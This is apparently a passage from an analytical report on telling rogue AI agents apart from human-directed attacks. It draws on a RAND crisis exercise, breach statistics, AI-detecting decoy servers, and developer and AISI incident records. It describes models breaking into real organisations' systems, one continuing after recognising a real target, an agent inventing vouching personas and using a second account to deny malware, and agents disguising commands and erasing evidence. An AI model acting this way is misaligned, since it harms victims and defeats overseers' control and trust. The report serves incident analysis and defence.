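People can benefit from blaming an AI. An operator who says "I never told it to do that" admits to carelessness instead of malice, which usually has milder consequences. A company that sells agents may not mind if they sound powerful enough to have a will of their own. A reader commenting on one of Shambaugh's posts argued that the AI community benefits from blurring the line between what users do on purpose and what the software does, because deliberate harm can then pass for an innocent error. People can also profit from the story. Li mentions a cryptocurrency that rose 1,800 percent on the idea that Moltbook's agents were sentient, and somebody launched a Rathbun coin within two hours of Shambaugh's story spreading. Shambaugh suspects that opportunists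 with no connection to the operator launched it.

An agent's independence is easy to fake because the public sees what the agent does, while its instructions are visible only to the operator. An operator can tell an agent to complain about its treatment, insist that nobody instructed it and apologise afterwards. In a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg said of MJ Rathbun that nobody can know an agent is autonomous without seeing the prompt. Some Wikipedia editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was a real bot. Another editor replied that this made no practical difference, because they would treat a human pretending to be an agent in the same way.

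In the cases so far, people sent TomWikiAssist to Wikipedia, ran the comment farm on Moltbook and ordered the Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. An investigator who assumed a person was behind each one would have been right. The sceptic can add that even an agent that chooses its own actions is running because somebody switched it on and stopped watching, so blaming the AI lets that person off too lightly.

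### Where the sceptic goes wrong

This is a strong argument for looking for an operator, but the operator may not have ordered what the agent did. OpenAI operated the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, but says it authorised neither break-in.

OpenAI's word that it lost control of its agents is not enough, because any company would rather admit to that than to ordering a break-in. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' own records also support OpenAI's account. Outside investigators read those records, which would be hard to explain as an excuse invented afterwards. The Medicare case depends much more on OpenAI's word.

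Motive doesn't always support the same explanation either. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed the engineer who used it. Jacobs had an easy excuse but didn't use it. Instead, he defended the agent's work and said that Wikipedia's editors seemed "quite disoriented and terrified", according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*.

The cases in which sceptics correctly suspected a human operator are also a biased sample. TomWikiAssist, MJ Rathbun and the prophets of Moltbook became famous because they published things people wanted to share, and an operator who wants attention will set up that kind of agent. OpenAI's agents on DseWiki and in the Medicare portal were not writing for the public, and they went unnoticed for weeks or months. A hidden operator is therefore a good first guess when an agent announces its independence and blogs about its grievances, but a much less safe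 one when an agent is not writing for the public.

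## RAND's crisis exercise: officials given a rogue AI as one suspect

After a deadly cyberattack, a government might have to respond before anybody knew whether a person had ordered it. In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation that works on public policy and security, rehearsed that situation with current and former officials and researchers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, which RAND calls Robot Insurgency.

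### The scenario and the players

Each run took about two hours and simulated a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The players diagnosed the crisis, discussed courses of action that their fictional staffs had prepared, and recommended what the president should do.

In the first turn, the players learned of a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. A fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world, but the players got no information about who was responsible.

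The second turn was set a week later. The players received confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate with the players.

Smith and colleagues don't describe how the fictional government found this out, and the players never had to identify the culprit from evidence. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it about a week after shutting the intruders out, but Australia waited nearly three months.

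| Run | Current or former government | RAND and other analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 33 | 50 |

*Who played in each run*

Only about a third of the players had worked in government, though some had been very senior, including former deputy secretaries. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. RAND wanted a broad mix, which is reasonable for an exercise meant to collect ideas, but only the fourth run shows how a group of officials would handle the problem.

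### How the suspect changed the response

All four groups discussed who had most likely carried out the attack. Smith and colleagues mention China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent and "some other source" as suspects, but don't record which one the players named first or how many players favoured each. China clearly got a lot of attention, because the report's heading for this part of the discussion singles out possible Chinese involvement.

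The players favoured "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspect | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | An assertive response, to head off Chinese moves elsewhere | Opponent |
| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI agent | Locking down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Essential partner |

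*Responses by suspect, from Smith and colleagues*

The responses conflict mainly over China. A government could pursue terrorists and a rogue AI at the same time, with Chinese help against both, but it could hardly confront China while asking for that help. The urgent diplomatic question was therefore whether China had ordered the attack. The difference between terrorists and a rogue AI would matter more to the people trying to stop the attack, because arresting terrorists might stop agents they controlled, whereas a rogue AI has nobody behind it to arrest.

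The players also suggested steps worth taking whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would reduce the harm from a wrong first guess, but they could also destroy evidence, including the copy of the AI that some players wanted to capture for study.

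### Evidence the players wanted

Players in every run wanted the government to be able to analyse and attribute AI-enabled attacks quickly. Smith and colleagues say this includes being able to trace an AI agent's origin or owner and determine whether its attack was accidental or intentional.

These are better questions than "China, terrorists or a rogue AI?", because that list confuses where an agent came from with whether anyone gave it orders. An agent built in China could have attacked on orders from the government or a criminal, or without orders from anyone. A tool that traced ownership would have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but it would not have shown that OpenAI had lost control of its agents. In the exercise, the same tool might have led to a Chinese company that had also lost control of its agents. Players who relied only on that result could have chosen the response meant for an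 attack by the Chinese state.

The distinction "accident or intentional" can also be unclear when an AI acts without orders. OpenAI's agents hardly broke into Hugging Face by accident, but no person had told them to do it. Investigators would have to specify whether they meant the AI's intention or a person's.

The players doubted that the government could answer such questions alone. Most AI expertise is in private companies, and officials would need the owners of the affected networks to tell them what the AI had been doing there. Some players proposed an analysis team inside government, and others proposed a standing arrangement with AI companies. The second option would be awkward because the company best able to identify an agent might also be the one that had lost control of it.

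This is a list of what players wished for, and nobody checked it against what American agencies can already do. A junior analyst playing a cabinet member may not know what the intelligence agencies have. The notetakers also recorded needs that the discussion only implied, so some items may reflect RAND's interpretation as much as the players' views.

Part of the problem long predates AI agents. RAND ran a cyber crisis exercise six times in 1995, using the same "Day After" method. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) concluded that the United States lacked an adequate warning system for telling a strategic attack from espionage or an accident. It also mentioned that system failures and thrill-seeking hackers could cause confusion. Thirty years later, players were still asking for a way to tell an attack from an accident, but they also had to consider that the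 attacker might be an AI acting without human direction.

### Who put the AI on the list

The scenario very probably gave players a rogue AI as a possible cause. In RAND's summary of the first turn, before the cause was confirmed, the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems "to contain AI agents". That idea could have come up in discussion, but it appears in the scenario outline, and the players worked from courses of action written for them. Smith and colleagues do not record whether any player suggested an AI without being prompted.

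The players would have found it hard not to think of an AI even without that line. The exercise belongs to a series on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, and also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. The targets included robots and self-driving cars, which bring AI to mind even though a human hacker could attack them too. In terms of the car experiment, it was as if everyone had been given the full tree with one branch pointed out.

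The players may also have given some of their reasoning about suspects after they knew the answer. At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asked them to look back at their first responses. The report combines notes from both turns and all four runs, so it isn't always clear when a player made a particular point.

For comparison, *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes three games with no AI theme, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Experts again played a Principals Committee facing a deadly cyberattack, and the attacker was Russia, China or Iran. Every suspect named in the Russian game was human. One security firm blamed the Russian government, another blamed politically motivated hackers, and social media users spread rumours blaming oil companies or green activists.

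In the Chinese game, players knew that the evidence against China was weak. But China was also moving against Taiwan at the time, and Harding writes that this seemed to quieten questions about who was responsible. One player still warned that the attack "may or may not be of Chinese origin". Players had partly relied on a plausible motive and convenient timing in place of evidence, and officials could do the same in a real crisis started by a rogue AI.

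Harding's players did not ask about the attacker's intent, which somewhat surprised the researchers. When the researchers raised it, most players said it didn't matter. RAND's players specifically wanted to know whether the attack was an accident, most likely because their suspects included a rogue AI, and attacks by governments or activists are rarely accidents. The comparison is loose, because the two exercises had different players and Harding's discussion of intent was partly about whether the attacker had meant to kill. Still, it suggests that adding an AI to the list of suspects changes what evidence people ask for, which may help an investigation more than any change in how likely they think it is that an AI was responsible.

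An exercise about AI can also tell players who the attacker is. On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, CSIS ran a game for members of two US House committees. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a specially trained AI agent played the Chinese government and attacked ports, then the AI-enabled software that schedules cargo. The members had to decide what to defend. They had no reason to ask whether an AI was acting without orders, because they knew from the start that they were playing against China.

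### How much weight the exercise can bear

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a good reason for running such games in a 1987 essay quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2020). He wrote that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them, however hard they think. A game can help because another player may think of them. By this standard Robot Insurgency was useful, because it made 50 people work through a cause that some of them might have overlooked. But because the designers supplied that cause, the exercise could not test whether the players would have thought of it themselves.

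RAND doesn't present the exercise as a controlled experiment. It cites a 1996 chapter by Edward Parson to explain what games are good for. According to A Horse of Peas' *Parson* (2007), Parson thought games could produce fresh insights but were unsuitable for most experiments, because researchers can't easily repeat them under controlled conditions. RAND changed the scenario slightly between runs, so its four groups did not face exactly the same problem.

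The sample is also effectively smaller than 50 players, because people in a meeting influence one another. There are only four observations of whether a group would think of an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later exercise in the series, about viruses designed with AI, which had 119 participants in ten runs. More runs would make Robot Insurgency's findings about responses more reliable, but they wouldn't show whether players would think of an AI on their own if the scenario kept suggesting one.

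To test that, RAND could give the first-turn briefing to officials who don't work on AI, under a neutral title and with every mention of agents removed. Each player would write down possible culprits before anyone spoke. Individual lists would matter because four group discussions could easily mislead. Even if half of all such groups would think of a rogue AI unprompted, there would be a 1 in 16 chance (0.5⁴) that none of the four did. RAND may instead let future players attribute the attack quickly, which could show whether better evidence changes their decisions.

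Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, is more hostile to such scenarios in general. He calls them a form of fiction and complains that news media treat them as evidence of a threat. He mainly criticizes AI companies that rehearse disasters while lobbying Congress, though he traces the method back to RAND. His criticism would be fair against anyone who cited Robot Insurgency to show that rogue AIs are likely to attack power grids. It is weaker against the finding about responses, which doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is.

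Playing the game may make its subject seem more threatening, the effect Slovic and colleagues warned of. In the 1995 exercises, Molander and colleagues noticed that players almost always came to see the problem as more serious as they went on, and that their own views as researchers had changed in the same way. This could be because the players were learning about a real danger, or simply because they had spent hours discussing it.

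By July 2026, the same two suspects had also come up outside RAND's exercise. After the Hugging Face attack, the newsletter NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quoted an unnamed but well-known person in AI policy on what would happen if the power grid failed and nobody knew whether the cause was "China or a rogue AI". The person was sure that officials wouldn't jump to a conclusion. This is weak evidence about officials in general, because the person follows AI closely and was replying to a post about OpenAI's agents. The post described a different scenario, in which a group of people used an AI agent to attack the grid and China got the blame, but the reply didn't mention the group.

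## How often AI systems cause unexplained incidents

RAND's players took a rogue AI seriously because the scenario strongly hinted at one. An investigator with a real incident needs to know how often rogue AI is the cause, but nobody seems to have measured this. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study the detection of AI attackers, write that policymakers "currently lack an empirical basis" for assessing the threat. The only existing counts were made for other purposes, and each leaves out a great deal.

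### Breaches with missing details

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the latest edition of its Data Breach Investigations Report, can give a rough idea of how much goes unexplained, though the amount depends heavily on what one wants explained.

| Missing detail | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Whether an outsider, insider or partner was responsible | About 1% |
| What kind of outsider was responsible | About 14% |
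| The motive | About 20%, including accidents that had none |
| At least one hacking or malware technique | Between 36% and 48% |

*Rough estimates from Verizon's sample sizes and rankings*

Verizon doesn't publish these shares. The first three come from comparing the 22,624 breaches that have a recorded type of action with the smaller numbers that also have the other details recorded. The last comes from a category called "Other", where Verizon puts techniques it couldn't classify "due to limited visibility". "Other" ranks between ransomware, at 48 percent of breaches, and stolen passwords, at 36 percent. Many of the breaches in this category are otherwise well understood. For example, investigators may know which gang demanded the ransom but not how the gang moved between machines.

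AI systems could have caused more than 14 percent of the incidents, because misattributed cases count as explained. The retailer whose own agent copied its customer records, for example, would not be in the 14 percent, because its investigators thought they had an explanation. Rogue AI could therefore be common even if very few incidents were unexplained, and a large unexplained share would not show that rogue AI had caused any of them.

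Verizon's analysts also treat odd findings with suspicion. "When we hear hooves, we think horses, not zebras", they write, because a unique finding is more likely to be a data problem than a real surprise. This is a good rule for statisticians, but the first few breaches by rogue agents would look a lot like data problems.

The other large source is Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant in 2025. Its best-known figures show how intruders got in, with software flaws accounting for 32 percent of cases and voice phishing, in which a caller tricks an employee, for 11 percent. These percentages include only cases where investigators could identify the way in, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) notes. They might therefore stay the same even if the number of unsolved cases doubled.

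Google blames human and systemic failures for the vast majority of intrusions, and does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Google's Mandiant unit handles many serious break-ins, so this is good evidence against AI having caused a large share of them in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because the earliest known break-ins by rogue agents at outside organisations date from April 2026, after the period that either report covers.

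### Bybit and the problem of a first offence

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea within a week and listed addresses where the thieves had held the money. Verizon puts North Korean thefts for the whole year at a record $2.02 billion, so this one theft made up about three quarters of the total.

Investigators can attribute a theft like this because most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every payment. They can follow the coins from address to address, and if the coins end up alongside the proceeds of an earlier theft, the same people probably handled both. Malware, servers or laundering methods seen in earlier cases can also link a theft to the same people. Governments may also have secret intelligence. The FBI's public notice gave its conclusion and the addresses but not the full evidence.

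All of this evidence except the secret intelligence depends on matching a new theft to old ones. An unattributed theft lacks a match. The first theft by a rogue AI would lack one too, but so would the first theft by any new gang, and there are many new gangs. If the AI used a laundering service that North Korea also uses, investigators might wrongly match the theft to North Korea.

Unsolved thefts are a poor measure of AI activity. No confirmed case involves an AI agent stealing cryptocurrency from an exchange on its own initiative. The total value stolen is an even worse measure than the number of thefts, because a single case like the Bybit theft can determine who appears responsible for most of a year's losses.

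### Decoy servers

Reworr and Volkov set up a decoy server at Palisade Research with instructions addressed to an AI in its welcome message, some of its files and the output of common commands. One instruction mentions a secret command that works only with the name of the first American president.

A simple script ignores the hidden instructions because it can't interpret them. An attacker that enters the right name has understood the text but could be a person, so the server also measures how long the reply took. The researchers' own test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, and people need longer than that to read and type. Speed alone can't identify an AI agent, since most ordinary scripts are just as fast. The server counts an attacker as a potential AI agent if it follows the instructions, and as a confirmed one if it also replies quickly.

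By December 2025, Reworr and Volkov had recorded 16,629,593 interactions, with 14 potential AI agents and three confirmed ones, or one confirmed agent for every 5.5 million interactions. The 14 sightings came from only seven internet addresses, and six of the sightings came from two nearly identical addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers. The first eight sightings were among about 8.1 million interactions and the next six were among about 8.5 million, which gives no sign of an increase during 2025. With numbers this small, a real increase could easily have been missed.

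The rate would look higher if the project counted attackers instead of interactions, because the busiest address made 156,368 attempts, while most of the addresses with a suspected agent made one. The method also misses any AI that ignores the hidden instructions. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, an account of the project by one of its researchers, acknowledges that more advanced agents may prefer valuable targets or go undetected, and says the method's accuracy still had to be measured.

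The bigger problem is that a confirmed AI agent could be working for anyone. The most likely explanation is that somebody told all three to attack, given how many people experiment with hacking tools. Once an attacker has followed the first instruction, the server sends it a question about its original purpose and goals. A truthful answer might show whether the attack was part of its task. One fast attacker passed the other checks, but the researchers couldn't get it to reveal its instructions.

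Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to pay for better decoys, and they want existing decoy operators to start recording agents. This would make the count of AI attackers more accurate, but perhaps not the count of rogue ones. For example, the OpenAI agents that were looking up wages or medicine spending had no reason to log in to a random server.

### What testers found in their own records

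AI developers and testers can also look for rogue agents by checking what their own agents did. Anthropic started such a check two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By 30 July, Anthropic had found six runs in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. There were three victims, one of which was hit in four of the runs.

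In the tests, a model had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Once there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data | Recognised this in every run, and did not stop because of it |
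| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems ran, then used a security company's stolen credentials | Considered the possibility, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

*The break-ins that Anthropic reported in July 2026*

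Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April. But the public software directory that hosted Mythos 5's malicious package had security systems that removed it automatically after about an hour. These systems only had to detect malware, which a criminal could have uploaded just as easily. The directory's staff learned from Anthropic that the package was connected with an AI test.

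Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That reading is reasonable for the research model's run but generous for Opus 4.7. Nobody had authorised an attack on any of the three companies, so all the incidents count as rogue AI activity. A stricter count of only the models that recognised a real target and carried on anyway would include just the four Opus runs and one victim.

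Some press accounts made the incidents sound more deliberate than Anthropic did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026) says that Anthropic's models found a way out of an isolated sandbox. According to Anthropic, the way out was already open and no model deliberately tried to escape. Anyone who used press reports to count escapes would therefore misclassify these incidents.

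The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its own case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs.

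Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented people to vouch for the code and sent messages to real people. When a member of the public warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to back up the denial (Willison, 2026, citing AISI's technical paper).

AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm. A maintainer of the project rejected the code, so outsiders noticed this attack, but AISI doesn't say that any of them realised they were dealing with an AI in a government test. Someone who sees malware and fake accounts would normally suspect a criminal.

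AISI itself noticed only after three days. It had no system for monitoring this test as it ran, but its general security monitoring flagged the agent for sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found the rest of the activity when they reviewed the other runs.

In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't in that test, also carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks, this time in simulations.

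### Three rates that can't be combined

| Search | What it counted | Found | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworr and Volkov's decoy | Confirmed AI agents, with or without orders | 3 | 16,629,593 interactions | 1 in 5.5 million |
| Anthropic's review | Runs that broke into a real organisation | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's tests | Runs with any unsanctioned action on the internet | 10 | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |

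*Rates from searches for AI attackers and rogue agents*

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, even though both counts include Mythos 5. One reason is that AISI counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. By Anthropic's standard, AISI might have had nothing to report, since its agents gained only brief access to an isolated environment where the suspicious member of the public had opened the code. AISI also deliberately gave its agents access to the open internet, while many of Anthropic's 141,006 runs may never have reached it.

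Neither rate is a good guide to ordinary use, because both organisations had told their agents to hack something and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, so that the agent believed it could not solve the task within the rules. An agent that books flights is not encouraged to hack in these ways, and presumably breaks into other people's systems far less often.

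Even a low rate of misbehavior per task can produce many incidents. If agents worldwide carried out a billion tasks a day and one in 100 million ended in a break-in (both numbers are invented), there would be ten break-ins a day. An investigator needs to know what share of all incidents rogue agents cause. That share depends on how often agents misbehave, how many agents are running, and how many incidents have other causes.

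### Cases that nobody has looked for

All these counts include only the cases that somebody discovered. Anthropic's review found three victims of break-ins by its models, but if it caught only one in ten, there were about 30. The review probably caught a much larger share than that in the runs it covered, because Anthropic had complete records of them. But it covered only cybersecurity tests, and break-ins also happen during other tasks. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into the Medicare portal while looking up a statistic.

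Most of the known cases came to light between July and September 2026 because one discovery led people to look for others, so the dates don't mean there was a sudden outbreak of incidents. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and within two days found incidents going back to April. Searches that followed the Hugging Face attack also uncovered the Medicare intrusion and the DseWiki messages.

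Victims can't be relied on to discover these incidents. Hugging Face noticed its break-in, but Services Australia and the two companies that Anthropic reached apparently did not notice theirs, possibly in part because agents don't stay long. Google reports that intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone detected them, and 122 days in espionage cases. An agent looking for one figure may be gone within an hour, which leaves defenders much less time to catch it.

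Four victims are too few for a reliable percentage, and their cases are unusual because the developer eventually came forward in each one. If a victim blamed a break-in on criminals and the developer never checked the run responsible, the incident would appear in breach statistics as an ordinary crime and be missing from every count of rogue AI. None of the existing searches could find incidents of this kind, which are the subject of this report.

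Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population by marking and releasing some fish, then checking what share of a later catch is marked. The same method could work for break-ins by AI systems, including those nobody has identified. Suppose victims reported 20 break-ins that looked like the work of an AI, developers separately found 30 in their records, and six were on both lists. Developers would then have found 30 percent of the break-ins that victims reported. If the developers' 30 cases were also 30 percent of all such break-ins, the total would be about 100.

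The method assumes that victims and developers find incidents independently. In practice they would not, because a large, noisy attack is easier for both to find. This would make the overlap between their lists too big and the estimate too low. The bigger problem is that no one has the two lists, because victims seldom record that an intruder looked like an AI and developers seldom publish what they find.

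### An AI with no operator

In every confirmed case, the AI had an operator. OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and the Alibaba team were each running the agents that misbehaved, and could stop them once they knew. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out of the company's systems in any of its incidents, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of the environment that separated them from AISI's internal systems.

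In 2025, Juraj Jánošík of the security company ESET said that the world was far from having an AI that could do "its own thing" without a human giving it a purpose. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* quotes this among several relaxed views of the danger. Agents have since become much better at hacking, but Jánošík is still right in one sense, because every agent known to have broken into something was pursuing a task that a person gave it.

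The lack of confirmed cases would be stronger evidence that these incidents are rare if anyone had a good way of finding them. Investigators have solved nearly all of the known break-ins using a developer's or tester's records. A downloaded open-weight model running on hijacked computers would leave no such records, and its victims would probably blame the criminals who usually steal computing power.

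Still, an AI like that would have to keep stealing or paying for access to computers, and either would leave traces. In the run where Mythos 5 published malicious software, it tried several ways to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account, but all of them failed. If thousands of AIs were supporting themselves online, somebody would probably have traced at least one by now, though a handful could have gone unnoticed.

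### How much suspicion to start with

Between April and July 2026, rogue agents got into systems belonging to at least seven organisations in confirmed cases: Hugging Face, the three companies in Anthropic's review, and three Australian government bodies. At that pace, there would be about 21 victims in a year. Verizon's latest report covers roughly 22,000 breaches in a year, so that is about one victim of rogue AI for every 1,000 breaches.

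That figure is too unreliable to use as a base rate. It divides cases from 2026, which a few companies found in their own records, by breaches from an earlier year, which victims and investigators reported. It would be too low if most rogue agents go undiscovered, but too high for a typical investigator if developers have now fixed the faulty tests that caused many of these cases, or if ordinary breaches go unrecorded even more often than incidents caused by rogue agents.

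In the dental clinic example, a prior probability of one in 100 made a rogue AI the leading suspect, while one in 10,000 made it barely worth investigating. The available counts can't rule out either number, so any general estimate narrow enough to exclude one of them would be a guess.

The odds of a rogue AI are higher once investigators know that an AI carried out the attack, as Hugging Face did on 16 July, because the alternative is then a human-directed AI attack, which is much rarer than ordinary crime. Verizon reports that Anthropic took action against 793 users for malicious hacking-related activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Comparing the three incidents in Anthropic's review with those 793 users gives odds of about 1 to 264. But Anthropic rated fewer than 1 percent of the users, or seven at most, as a high or critical risk. If only those users are counted, the odds are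 at least 3 to 7.

Neither comparison is fair, because the periods differ and a single user can attack many organisations. The Chinese campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 had about thirty targets. But the results differ enormously depending on which cases investigators count as similar. When an AI has clearly carried out a sophisticated intrusion, it would be unwise to assume that somebody must have ordered it.

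A company that runs its own agents can estimate how often they cause faults on its systems more accurately than any of these figures can. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue advises readers to start from the published statistics and adjust them, and calls an organisation's own history the strongest evidence it has. If a company has traced two of its last 30 unexplained outages to its own agents, it should start the next investigation with odds of about 1 to 14 that an agent is responsible. This estimate is valid only if somebody checked the agents' records after every one of those outages.

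## What the cases share and what evidence would identify an AI actor

In most of the known incidents, the first investigator did not have or had not looked at the evidence that identified the cause.

| Incident | First explanation | True or best-supported cause | Who found it | Deciding evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's training servers | Misconfiguration or break-in | An agent in training | Alibaba's team | Alert times matched the agent's records | Not published |
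| Hugging Face | An outside attacker's AI | OpenAI's agents overstepping a test | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Both had found the same stolen credentials | 9 days |
| DseWiki | Unwanted edits | OpenAI's agents answering research questions | Outside researchers | Names, timing and OpenAI's confirmation | About 3 months |
| Medicare portal | None, as nobody noticed | An OpenAI agent looking up a statistic | OpenAI | Developer logs | 55 days, and 29 more before Australia heard |
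| Wikidata outage | Not recorded, probably crawlers | Unsettled; OpenAI's agents may have contributed | Wikimedia Foundation | Its own logs, re-examined after other cases | Up to 5 months |
| Three companies in Anthropic's review | None at the two companies reached | Claude models in a faulty test | Anthropic | Developer logs | Up to 3 or 4 months |
| Natanz | Poor parts and workmanship | Stuxnet | Outside security firms | Motor frequencies in the code | About a year |
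| Amazon's Cost Explorer | User error | An agent's deletion, under permissions that were too broad | Staff knew at once | The agent's instructions, still unpublished | None |
| TomWikiAssist | An agent choosing its own work | An agent its operator had sent | Wikipedia editors, by asking it | Its answer, then the operator's interview | Some days |
| MJ Rathbun | An agent acting alone | An agent with an operator; orders unsettled | The operator | The operator's own statement | About a week |

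*Delay runs from the first known activity to the identification of the cause. People ordered the attack on Natanz, and it involved no AI.*

Alibaba's team did not suspect an AI at first. Hugging Face recognised an AI but assumed that somebody had sent it. Services Australia and two of the companies in Anthropic's review had no explanation because they hadn't noticed an intrusion. Considering rogue AI as a possible cause would have helped Alibaba, and asking whether anyone had sent the AI might have helped Hugging Face. Neither would have helped Services Australia, which first had to detect the intrusion. Default explanations are therefore only part of the problem, and failure to detect intrusions may be the larger part.

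DseWiki is harder to classify because the moderator's beliefs are unknown. With TomWikiAssist and MJ Rathbun, people made the opposite mistake. They recognized that an AI was involved but overestimated how independently it acted. At Natanz, some staff apparently suspected sabotage but looked for it in the wrong place.

The people who found rogue agents usually had either the agents' records or a specific suspicion to test. The researchers who found DseWiki were looking for agents, and the Wikimedia Foundation went back to its logs after other organisations had found OpenAI's agents. Alibaba's team had the records but no such suspicion. It continued investigating because the alerts kept recurring without a pattern that fit its first guess.

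The two companies traced the Hugging Face break-in within days because the intrusion was easy to notice and agents had set off an alarm on OpenAI's network. OpenAI took nearly two months to find the Medicare intrusion, which nobody at the agency had noticed. OpenAI's agents account for four of the ten rows, so some of these patterns may reflect one company's tests and habits.

### What each kind of evidence can distinguish

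Investigators have to establish whether an AI carried out the activity and whether anyone told it to. Strong evidence on one question often doesn't help answer the other.

| Evidence | AI or human hands? | Ordered or not? | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer logs that include the instructions | Strong | Strong | Agents can disguise their actions; the company decides what to release |
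| A goal that serves no plausible sponsor | Weak | Fairly strong | The sponsor is one nobody thought of, or planted the goal as a decoy |
| Great skill spent on a trivial target | Moderate | Moderate | Skilled agents become cheap enough for petty criminals |
| No sign of anyone who gave orders or benefited | None | Weak | Careful criminals leave no sign either |
| The agent's own account of its task | Moderate | Weak | Somebody gave it a cover story |
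| Alerts that coincide with an agent's activity | Strong | None | The agent was always active, or ran somebody else's malware |
| Browser and traffic fingerprints | Strong in tests | None | Different software, or a model nobody has recorded |
| Speed, volume and round-the-clock work | Moderate | None | An ordinary script is as fast, and an agent can slow down |

*Ranked by how well each separates rogue AI activity from a human-directed AI attack. The ratings are judgements from the cases and studies, not measurements.*

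Developer logs rank first because they can contain the order itself or show that there wasn't one, but they are not a perfect record. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate or to erase evidence of how they got their answers. Eventually they could appear to run one command while running another. The agents' written reasoning revealed much of this, but such reasoning may be becoming less informative. According to Nolan, OpenAI's own tests of its newer model Astra found that the model's reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

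The company also controls who sees the logs. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack found gaps in the transcripts they received. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied a fuller set on 15 and 16 August, less than two weeks before the investigators published. OpenAI limited the review to roughly the week of the breach. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the developer's goodwill for future access. This is a good reason to compare a developer's logs with records that neither the developer nor its agents could have altered, though none of it suggests that the findings are wrong. The stolen credentials provided such evidence, since Hugging Face had found and replaced two of them before OpenAI asked.

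A strange goal is the best clue for a victim without the logs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to trick the program that scored their test, which would be of almost no use to a criminal. The clue becomes less reliable as the case becomes better known, because a criminal who has read about it can fake this clue by having an agent search for a benchmark's name before it steals customer records.

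Finding an operator does not count against rogue AI activity, because every confirmed rogue agent had one. A rogue AI incident should instead lack anyone who ordered the attack or gained from it. Failing to find such a person is only weak evidence of a rogue AI, because investigators often fail to find the people behind ordinary crimes. If they fail in 80 percent of human-directed attacks, another failure raises the odds of a rogue AI, relative to a human-directed attack, by a factor of at most 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8).

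### Recognising an agent from its behaviour

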